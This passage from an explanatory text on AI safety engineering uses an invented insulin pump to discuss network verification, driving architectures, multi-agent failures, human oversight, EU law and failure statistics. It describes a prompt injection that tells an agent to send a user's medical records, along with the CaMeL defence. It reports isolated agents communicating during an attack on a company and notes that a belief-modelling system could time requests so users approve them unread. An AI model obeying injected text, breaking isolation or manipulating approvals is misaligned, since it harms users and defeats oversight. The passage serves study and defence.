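For example, a small network has an input *x* between 0 and 2. One unit computes max(0, *x* − 1), another computes max(0, 1 − *x*), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

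1. Calculate the range of each unit. Both lie between 0 and 1.
2. Add the upper limits. The output is at most 2, which does not prove the claim.
3. Split the problem where a unit switches off, at *x* = 1.
4. Below 1, the first unit is always 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. Above 1, the roles are reversed and the output is again at most 1. This proves the claim.

Step 2 failed because the calculation ignored that the two units can't both be large. Splitting into cases restores this information, but the number of cases can double with every unit. A network with 300 such units could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the better verification tools are those that can avoid more of them.

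The best-known early success involved networks of that size in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original decision table took up gigabytes of memory, so researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and outputs either a recommended turn or "clear of conflict". In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks follow several rules, including that a network will not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their tool also found an input that broke another rule.

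Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Some of the networks were far larger than those of ACAS Xu.

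| Problem set in 2026 | What the networks do | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Control a simulated drone | 275 |
| ACAS Xu | Recommend turns to avoid a collision | 13,000 |
| ViT | Classify small pictures with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| cGAN | Generate pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million |
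| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million |

A network can appear in this table even if no tool proved anything about it, since a tool may run out of time. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers (the type of network behind language models) are tiny, but their proposers still had to simplify them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These networks classify only about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly. The tools try to prove that a network's answer stays the same when every colour value in a picture changes by up to 1/255, a difference nobody would see. Current language models have billions of trained numbers, and Zheng and colleagues think engineers should prove properties of the interfaces around such models rather than try to prove an entire model correct.

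The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so a tool that guesses has to be right about 94 per cent of the time to break even. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that causes it. Anyone can check that input by running the network on it, but it is harder to check a claim that no such input exists. This difficulty matters more as the tools become more complicated. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was produced in two months with an AI coding assistant.

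A subtler problem is that many proofs treat a network as a mathematical function with exact numbers, but computers round. In borderline cases, the network running on a chip can therefore break a limit that the mathematical function obeys. For 2026, the organisers tightened their check of counterexamples by running each one in a fixed software environment. They say this makes results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right in these cases.

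A pump controller with five inputs could be about the size of one ACAS Xu network, so a proof is a realistic aim. The manufacturer could prove that the network never proposes more than the dose cap allows, but a few lines of code outside the network can enforce the same limit with less effort. It would be more valuable to prove that more active insulin never leads to a larger dose, because a monitor that sees one dose at a time can't check that rule. The rule compares two runs of the same network. The competition's original specification language could not express such a comparison, but a new version released in 2026 can.

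Such a proof covers only the network. Two aircraft could still collide even if the network is proven never to report "clear of conflict" in a certain position, because the outcome also depends on the next recommendations and on how the aircraft respond. To prove that the aircraft will miss each other, engineers also need a model of the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues cite work that verified a neural controller for emergency braking together with equations for the car. The result depends on how accurate those equations are, just as any guarantee based on a world model depends on the accuracy of that model.

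### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving cars are the main practical test of whether the benefits of dividing a system outweigh the drawbacks. In a modular design, one part identifies objects, another predicts their movements, a third plans a path and a fourth steers. In an end-to-end design, engineers train a single network to turn camera images into steering commands or a planned path. NVIDIA demonstrated a simple version of the end-to-end design on real roads in 2016.

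Modular designs make faults easier to locate. When a car drives into a closed construction zone, its engineers can check whether the perception module failed to detect the cones or the planner failed to respond to them. They can also write a contract for each connection between parts, and test the planner on millions of invented scenes without producing realistic camera images. With an end-to-end network, they may have nothing to examine between the image and the steering.

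The main drawback is that a connection between parts can discard information. Suppose the perception part assigns a 40 per cent probability that a shape is a pedestrian, but reports only objects above 50 per cent. The planner then receives no report of the shape. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of hitting someone exceeds 1 in 10,000. A network trained end to end could learn to slow down for doubtful shapes because it doesn't have to decide halfway through whether each one is a pedestrian. Engineers can fix this in a modular design by passing on the probability, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues want the contract to include uncertainty. But they have to anticipate every kind of information the planner might need.

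A fair comparison is hard to find because companies use different cars, cities and definitions of failure. The clearest public results compare only planners. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which replays recorded traffic and lets the planner control a simulated car, a planner based largely on simple rules beat learned competitors. By 2024, a learned planner called PLUTO had reportedly outperformed the best rule-based one. All these planners received a list of objects from a perception system, so the results do not show whether engineers should remove the boundary between perception and planning.

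Many recent designs lie between the two. Engineers train the parts together, so that each adapts to the others, but keep readable outputs between the parts, such as detected objects and lanes. Waymo has described a system like this, with a separate layer that checks the planned path before the car follows it. The readable outputs help engineers find faults and give a guard something to check. But training the parts together also makes them depend on one another in ways that no contract records, so replacing one part alone can cause the trouble that Sculley and colleagues described.

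### Agents made of language models

Language-model agents have many of the same problems, and they are harder to check because their parts often communicate in ordinary sentences. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that an agent's reliability comes mainly from its architecture. He separates the planner, which is usually a language model, from a router that selects tools and a gateway that checks every command before it runs. Each tool has only the permissions it needs, and commands must follow a fixed format. He supports his argument with reasoning and an invented example about electric vehicles, not with measurements.

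One of his recommendations, idempotency, would help the insulin pump. A command is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Suppose the controller orders 2 units, the pump delivers them, and the confirmation gets lost. If the controller repeats "deliver 2 units", the user receives 4. If the command is instead "bring the total for request 17 to 2 units", the pump can detect that it has already delivered them and deliver no more. This works whether the sender is a neural network, a language model or a conventional program.

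Some developers divide a task among several agents with roles such as programmer and reviewer. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that minor errors can spread as one agent's output becomes another's input. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied how this happens. They read about 150 records of agents at work, identified 14 kinds of failure, and then had a language model classify more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems.

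A little over 40 per cent of the failures came from the design of the system or the specification of the task, for instance when an agent didn't keep to its assigned role or repeated finished steps. About a third arose between agents. In one case, a supervising agent needed to log in to a service, and a second agent had found in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number. No contract between the agents included this requirement. The second agent didn't pass it on and the supervisor didn't request it, so the login failed repeatedly.

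A little over a fifth of the failures were in checking the result. One system's reviewing agents confirmed that the chess program it had written compiled, but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues reorganised that system to include better checks, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25 to about 41 per cent. That is a large gain from architecture alone, but the system still failed most tasks. Developers have since replaced the models these systems ran on, so the failure rates are out of date, though better models do not by themselves supply missing specifications.

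Adding agents as reviewers may not help, because copies of one model share its faults. Suppose three copies estimate the carbohydrate in a meal and the pump uses the answer that at least two of them support. If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three misjudge the same meals, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

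Dividing an agent into parts helps most clearly against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose the pump's user asks an assistant to look up her lunch on a restaurant's website and enter the carbohydrate content. The page might contain hidden instructions to send her medical records to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

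CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates instructions from untrusted data:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "fetch the page, extract the grams, enter the number".
2. A quarantined model reads the page and extracts the number. It has no access to tools.
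3. A conventional interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks this record against a security policy, for example that medical records may go only to the user's doctor.

The hidden text never reaches the model that decides which actions to take, so it can't add a step to the program. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model ignores hidden instructions. Most defences instead train a model to ignore them, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but still possible.

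The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without it. The agent with CaMeL also had to process nearly three times as much text. Some tasks are hard to fit into the design because the right steps depend on what the untrusted material contains. For example, "Do what my doctor asks in the email" would require the agent to make a new plan after reading the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

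CaMeL also can't ensure that the data is accurate. If the restaurant's page overstates the carbohydrate, the interpreter will enter the wrong number as long as it is within the permitted range. The dose cap would limit the harm, because it doesn't use the meal estimate.

Someone must also write the security policies. If the policies are too strict, the system will keep asking the user for permission, and people who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

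All these designs assume that the parts interact only through the connections their engineers specified. In July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during the incident in which they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The contract should therefore list isolation as a guarantee that engineers must test, with a monitor outside the agents' reach to detect when it fails. Until engineers have tested the isolation, they should not multiply the agents' failure rates as if the failures were independent.

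## Arranging human oversight that works

When a monitor detects a problem that it can't resolve, most designs leave the decision to a person. Meyer-Vitali's fourth principle goes further and gives a person the overview, the final decision and the responsibility in every case. But a person with the final decision doesn't necessarily prevent any harm. For example, a pump user who taps "accept" without reading won't stop a bad dose.

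### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They conclude that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can do something that changes the outcome, such as refusing a dose. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no such power.
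- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise the danger and choose a remedy. She doesn't need to know everything about the system.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to be awake and paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

The pump's user does not meet the third condition while she is asleep, which is about eight hours a day. She may also fail the fourth, because someone who has had a frightening episode of low blood sugar might refuse good doses for weeks.

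Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a manufacturer can't make the user responsible by saying so in the manual. If the display doesn't show how much insulin is still active from earlier doses, she can't know that a new dose is too large, and the responsibility stays with the people who designed the display. People seem to feel this themselves. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

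The definition is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the setting. It is a good checklist for working out why an arrangement would fail. The manufacturer can't use it to predict how many unsuitable doses users will catch, so somebody has to measure that.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current consolidated text, developers must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

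- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator or court will have to decide what each product needs. The pump's stop button would have to switch the pump to its fallback, a small background dose.

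For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the article, but little about intentions. They also point out that it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for the pump, because a user who sees "no exercise recorded" knows that the controller has no record of her bicycle ride. The article also requires only that people be aware of automation bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to show that they resist it.

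None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the dates. The original dates in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, and the new ones come from the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
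| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The pump belongs in the lower row. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the final compromise kept both the AI rules and the medical device rules for AI in medical devices, although industry associations wanted only the medical device rules to apply. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category.

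Systems put on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A manufacturer could therefore sell a pump in early 2028 and leave its display unchanged for years.

### Approving, supervising or reviewing

Oversight can take place before, during or after an action. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, describe a person who decides on each output as "in the loop", one who mainly monitors as "on the loop", and one who decides whether and how to use the system at all as "in command". For the pump, doctors and regulators would be in command.

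| Arrangement | What the pump does | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each dose | Waits for her answer | Accepts or refuses about ten proposals a day | It can't dose while she sleeps, and approval becomes a habit |
| Supervise and interrupt | Delivers unless she stops it | Watches, or responds to alarms | She has to notice in time, and can't take insulin back out |
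| Review afterwards | Delivers | Goes through the week's doses with her doctor | It is too late to change those doses |

If carefully checking a dose before approving it takes two minutes, ten doses a day take about 120 hours a year. Few people will spend that long checking a pump that is nearly always right, so the manufacturer could ask for approval only when a dose is unusually large or is based on doubtful data.

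Reviews can find faults that nobody could see in a single dose. One episode of low blood sugar after a bicycle ride may be bad luck, but a low after each of the last six rides suggests a fault in the controller. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on research about public accountability to divide such a review into three phases: someone reports what happened, others question the report, and they reach a judgment. The judgment can lead to a remedy, such as a change that prevents the same failure from recurring. To get the pump fixed, the doctor needs access to its settings or a manufacturer who responds when she reports a problem.

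The choice of oversight depends mostly on how fast harm develops and whether anyone can undo it. An assistant that drafts letters can work unsupervised until someone reads the drafts. A dose of insulin can't be taken back, but it takes hours to act, so the user can still eat something to counter it. The driver of an automated car may have two seconds to take over.

#### What happened when coding agents asked for permission

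Coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer, have become a large, unplanned test of how people respond to requests for approval. Many of them ask before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 per cent of permission requests.

That number alone does not prove that users have stopped reading. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user approves 930. If she reads every request, the 70 she refuses may include all ten harmful ones. If she refuses 70 at random, she will stop fewer than one harmful request on average. The approval rate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would have to plant some harmful requests or measure how long users look at a request before answering.

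Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares how new and experienced users oversee an AI agent. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the agent and interrupting it. This may be sensible, since a person who watches a task unfold can understand more than one who sees isolated commands, but it may also be a result of fatigue. Anthropic sells the agent, and its figures do not include how many harmful actions either group stopped.

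Reducing how often agents request permission is a more promising remedy than asking people to try harder. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining an agent to permitted files and network connections had reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. Mistakes can do less damage within those limits, and the remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

### What the person sees, and when

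Someone who sees the machine's answer first tends to stay close to it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who reads that a computer rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. The score anchors the judge, who then notices the facts that agree with it. One remedy is to withhold the output until the person has formed her own view. The pump could have its user enter the dose she expects before it shows its own, and warn her if the two differ by more than half a unit.

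This takes longer, and people like such systems less. It would also do little to help a new user who doesn't know what dose to expect. The manufacturer might reserve it for large doses, or for the first weeks after an update.

A system can also select which cases a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe one method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts alone. Otherwise a person must choose from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when the system limited their choices this way, but they can't choose the right answer when the set omits it.

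The same limit applies to any preselection. A user who reviews all 1,000 of the invented pump's proposals catches 8 of the 10 unsuitable ones. If software selects 100 proposals for review and includes 7 of the unsuitable ones, she can catch at most 7, so she does a tenth of the work but is slightly less safe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how carefully she would really have checked the other 900. Explanations might help her with the proposals she does review, though experiments on them gave mixed results.

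### The arithmetic of alarms

If the pump delivers doses by itself, its user needs an alarm. Suppose the software checks every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, whether her glucose is heading for a level that calls for action, and that this is true in 1 per cent of checks. Suppose also that the alarm sounds in 95 per cent of dangerous cases and stays silent in 95 per cent of safe ones.

- Dangerous checks per day: 96 × 0.01 = 0.96
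- Real alarms: 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9
- False alarms: 95.04 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8
- All alarms: about 5.7

Even with 95 per cent accuracy, only about one alarm in six is real, because real dangers are rare. The detector of unfamiliar cases has the same problem.

A user who gets 40 alarms a week, about 33 of them false, will start to ignore some. If she ignores half and can't tell which are real, she responds to half of the 95 per cent of dangers that the alarm detects, or 47.5 per cent of all dangers. She would do as well with an alarm that missed more than half the dangers if she always responded to it.

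A less sensitive alarm can therefore protect her better. Suppose the engineers raise the threshold, so that the alarm detects only 90 per cent of dangers but sounds in 1 per cent of safe checks. She now gets about 1.8 alarms a day, and nearly half are real. If this persuades her to respond to 90 per cent of alarms, she catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the dangers. The change helps as long as she responds to more than about 53 per cent. An alarm's performance thus depends partly on how people respond to it, and a manufacturer who tests only the software is likely to choose the wrong threshold.

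### Why attention fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal operation, but loses that skill because the machine does the normal work. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and people can't stay attentive to that for more than about half an hour.

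Automation bias gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. If 1 dose in 100 is unsuitable, the pump's user encounters one about every ten days. If the manufacturer reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000, she encounters one about every 1,000 days. The pump is much safer, but she has almost no practice at catching unsuitable doses and no recent reason to check. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. Automation bias is therefore hard to correct with a warning, because most of the time it saves effort and does no harm.

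In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues also found evidence of lost skill among experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

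#### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

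| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.02 seconds | She begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 miles per hour |

Uber's algorithm tracked the pedestrian until the crash, although Kowald and colleagues write that it did not detect her. The failure was in how the system responded. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency of this kind and relied on the operator to do so. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

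The operator had causal power because she could brake and steer. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports the investigators' estimate that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg. But this operator was not paying attention. She had spent 34 per cent of her time in the car glancing at her phone, according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

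The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Marc Green objects to this order in *Death By Uber 4*. The cars had completed the test route 72 times without incident, and he thinks a loss of vigilance was inevitable after that. "Inevitable" is too strong for a decision to look at a phone, but he is right that prevention should have started with Uber. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. A company can't rely on a person to do something that people typically fail to do. Still, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

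#### Keeping attention up, and testing it

People whose job is oversight need work that holds their attention. Drawing on workshops, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and a role that people find meaningful. An employer can also shorten shifts or put two people in the car. A manufacturer can do little of this for a pump user, who isn't employed to oversee the pump and has no colleague to take over at night, so the pump should need as little sustained attention as possible.

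Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can backfire. An overseer who has to write a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it. Requiring an equally long report for a sample of the outputs she accepted would remove the incentive to avoid overrides.

People get better at noticing a system's errors when their training includes examples of them. Airport security also tests screeners as they work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener finds them. If the user has agreed beforehand, the pump could run a similar test by occasionally displaying a dose that is much too large and never delivering it.

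If a user refuses 16 of 20 planted doses, her measured catch rate is 80 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent, so the manufacturer would have to combine results from many users. Frequent tests will also inflate the measured rate, because people look harder when they expect to find something.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better.

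The results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them tended to improve on people's results when people were better, but to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. A person who can't outperform the AI usually can't tell when it is wrong, so she overrides good answers as well as bad ones.

This is a serious problem for the principle that a person should always have the final decision, but not a decisive one, because average accuracy can be the wrong measure for safety. Without a user, the invented pump would be right 990 times in 1,000. With the user from the earlier example, who also refuses many suitable doses, the number of correct decisions falls to 899. That is worse by the measure used in most experiments, but the pump now delivers 2 unsuitable doses instead of 10. Her oversight is well worth having if a wrongly refused dose causes a slightly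 high reading and an unsuitable one could put her in hospital.

A large Swedish trial suggests that dividing the work may be better than having a person check every answer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening programmes. In the trial, which included more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored the images in one group. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read the rest, so a person still read every image. In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, with 44 per cent less reading work. The final results, in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the benefit doesn't come from the division of work alone.

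### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that are not good enough to use.

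Suppose an agency wants to use an unreliable score to decide who gets a benefit. The public would object to a fully automatic decision, so the agency requires an official to sign each one. The official has three minutes per case and nearly always follows the score. The agency can now say that a person makes the decisions, and when a wrong decision harms someone, the official takes the blame and the agency keeps using the score. Requiring a signature has reduced the pressure to fix the score without reducing the number of errors.

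Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but think it would be premature to abandon oversight. They cite cases where people caught a machine's errors. In one, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied in 2020, a fault caused a child-welfare hotline's software to show some staff the wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They had other information about each family, which gave them the epistemic access that the official with three minutes lacks.

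Defenders of the AI Act could also point out that Article 14 is one of several requirements. It is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the others, including those on accuracy and robustness, so on paper a person's approval can't excuse a system that performs poorly on either. Whether this holds in practice depends on regulators, who have not yet had to enforce it.

These replies show that oversight can work, and Green can accept that. But he demands evidence in each case, which neither the replies nor the four conditions provide. An honest manufacturer would adopt his rule voluntarily, measure how many planted bad doses users catch, and rely on oversight only as far as the results justify.

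### The maturity matrix and theory of mind

Meyer-Vitali's own tool for deciding how much to delegate is a grid. Mulder and Meyer-Vitali, in *A Maturity Model for Collaborative Agents in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2023), classify an AI system by its agency and by how it communicates with its team. The agency axis has four levels:

1. Human trusted: the system is a tool, and people use it at their own responsibility.
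2. Situational autonomy: it acts by itself for limited periods, often on request.
3. Preferred autonomy: it normally decides, while people stand by and remain responsible.
4. AI trusted: it learns and adapts without human intervention.

The communication axis runs from sharing tasks and plans, through sharing what each member has learned, to taking account of what other members believe and intend. In 2024, Meyer-Vitali and Mulder added a fourth level, "motivating", and a third axis for social reach, with levels for the individual, the organisation, the industry and society. This makes a cube with 64 positions.

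A pump that proposes doses would be at the lowest level of agency, and one that delivers them while the user stands by would be at the third. A pump that waits for approval by day and acts alone at night is harder to place. The cube could help a team notice that two members disagree about what the pump may do alone. But "maturity" suggests that higher is better, and at the highest level of agency the system adapts without human intervention, which conflicts with the principle that people should approve its actions. A manufacturer might have good reasons to keep its pump at the lowest level permanently.

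The 2023 paper says that it validates the matrix, but it only demonstrates it. Mulder and Meyer-Vitali placed five applications in the matrix, all from their own project on energy use in buildings. These included software that controls room temperature and a support assistant for maintenance engineers. They did not ask anyone else to place the same systems, so we don't know whether two assessors would agree. They also did not examine whether a system's position predicts anything, such as how often people override the system or how many accidents it has. The 2024 paper does not test the cube.

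Their use of theory of mind, the ability to recognise that others have beliefs and intentions that may differ from one's own, is also untested. Meyer-Vitali and Mulder want both people and software agents to have it, so that each can take account of what the others know. For instance, if an insulin pump delivers 2 units but the confirmation doesn't reach the user's phone, she may think she has had no insulin. A pump could infer this from only a list of the messages that arrived, and warn her before she injects more with a pen. Engineers could build and test this today.

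More ambitious systems for modelling a user's beliefs carry a risk that the paper mentions only in passing, when it says that theory of mind makes it easier to "even manipulate" others. A system that can predict what its user believes can also predict when she will approve a request without reading it. If its developers train it to get requests approved, it may learn to ask at those moments. Researchers have tested language models on stories about characters with false beliefs, but a good score doesn't show that a model will help its overseer notice mistakes. To test that, an experimenter would have to give some users a drug pump that tracks their beliefs and others an ordinary one, plant the same unsuitable doses in both, and count how many each group refuses.

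## Showing how rarely the system fails, before and after release

An experimenter who plants unsuitable doses controls how often users see them, so she gets an answer within weeks. Real dangerous lows should be far too rare to measure that quickly. The invented pump's target is at most one per 100,000 patient-days, and the best trial result a manufacturer can hope for is none. A trial with no dangerous lows is stronger evidence the longer it runs.

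### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*.

1. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ.
2. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, a run without failures has less than a 5 per cent chance whenever *np* is greater than 3, which means whenever *p* is greater than 3/*n*.
3. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

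The pump's target requires 3/*n* to be 1/100,000, so the manufacturer needs 300,000 patient-days without a dangerous low, for example from 1,000 patients over 300 days. A single low during the trial would raise the requirement to about 474,000 patient-days. A pump that only just met the target would cause three lows in 300,000 patient-days on average, and would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Even a pump ten times better than the target would fail about one such trial in four.

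The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions match those of real use, and that nobody changes the system during the test. Independence is doubtful for the pump, because one person's 300 days are much alike. If we count each patient as one trial, a test in which none of 1,000 patients is harmed shows only that the pump harms fewer than 3 people in 1,000 over that period. Among 10,000 users, it could still harm up to about 30 people like the commuter who cycles after breakfast.

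Stricter targets quickly become impossible to test. The driver-assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed aims for one failure in 100 million hours. To support that figure, his company would need 300 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 vehicles running without pause for 34 years. It would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

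Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached this conclusion about software in aircraft, trains and power plants. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. Her probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

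so she should expect an even chance of another failure-free period as long as the first. Suppose the pump passes its 300,000-day trial and the manufacturer sells it to 10,000 people. They will use it for another 300,000 patient-days in the first month, and the observer should give an even chance that at least one of them has a dangerous low.

Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The most troublesome faults tend to appear first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

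Very low failure targets can be meaningful even when nobody can test whether a system meets them. A limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours allows a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That is a reasonable requirement for one of an aircraft's many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

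Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Road crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were slightly safer than human drivers would take far longer, because the company would have to distinguish two similar rates.

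### What can fill the gap

#### Evidence from before the test

Before testing begins, a manufacturer usually has some belief about how reliable the pump is, based on how its engineers built it and what their checks found. Bayesian methods can combine this belief with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference, an early version of which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2011, requires the manufacturer to specify much less.

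Suppose the manufacturer states only that it is 90 per cent confident that the pump causes at most one dangerous low per million days. The analyst fills in the rest of the belief in the least favourable way:

1. She places the 90 per cent at exactly one low per million days, the worst rate that the statement allows.
2. She places the other 10 per cent just above the target of one per 100,000. A pump that is only slightly too dangerous is the kind most likely to get through a trial unnoticed.
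3. She multiplies each share by the chance that such a pump would complete the trial without a low, and compares the results.

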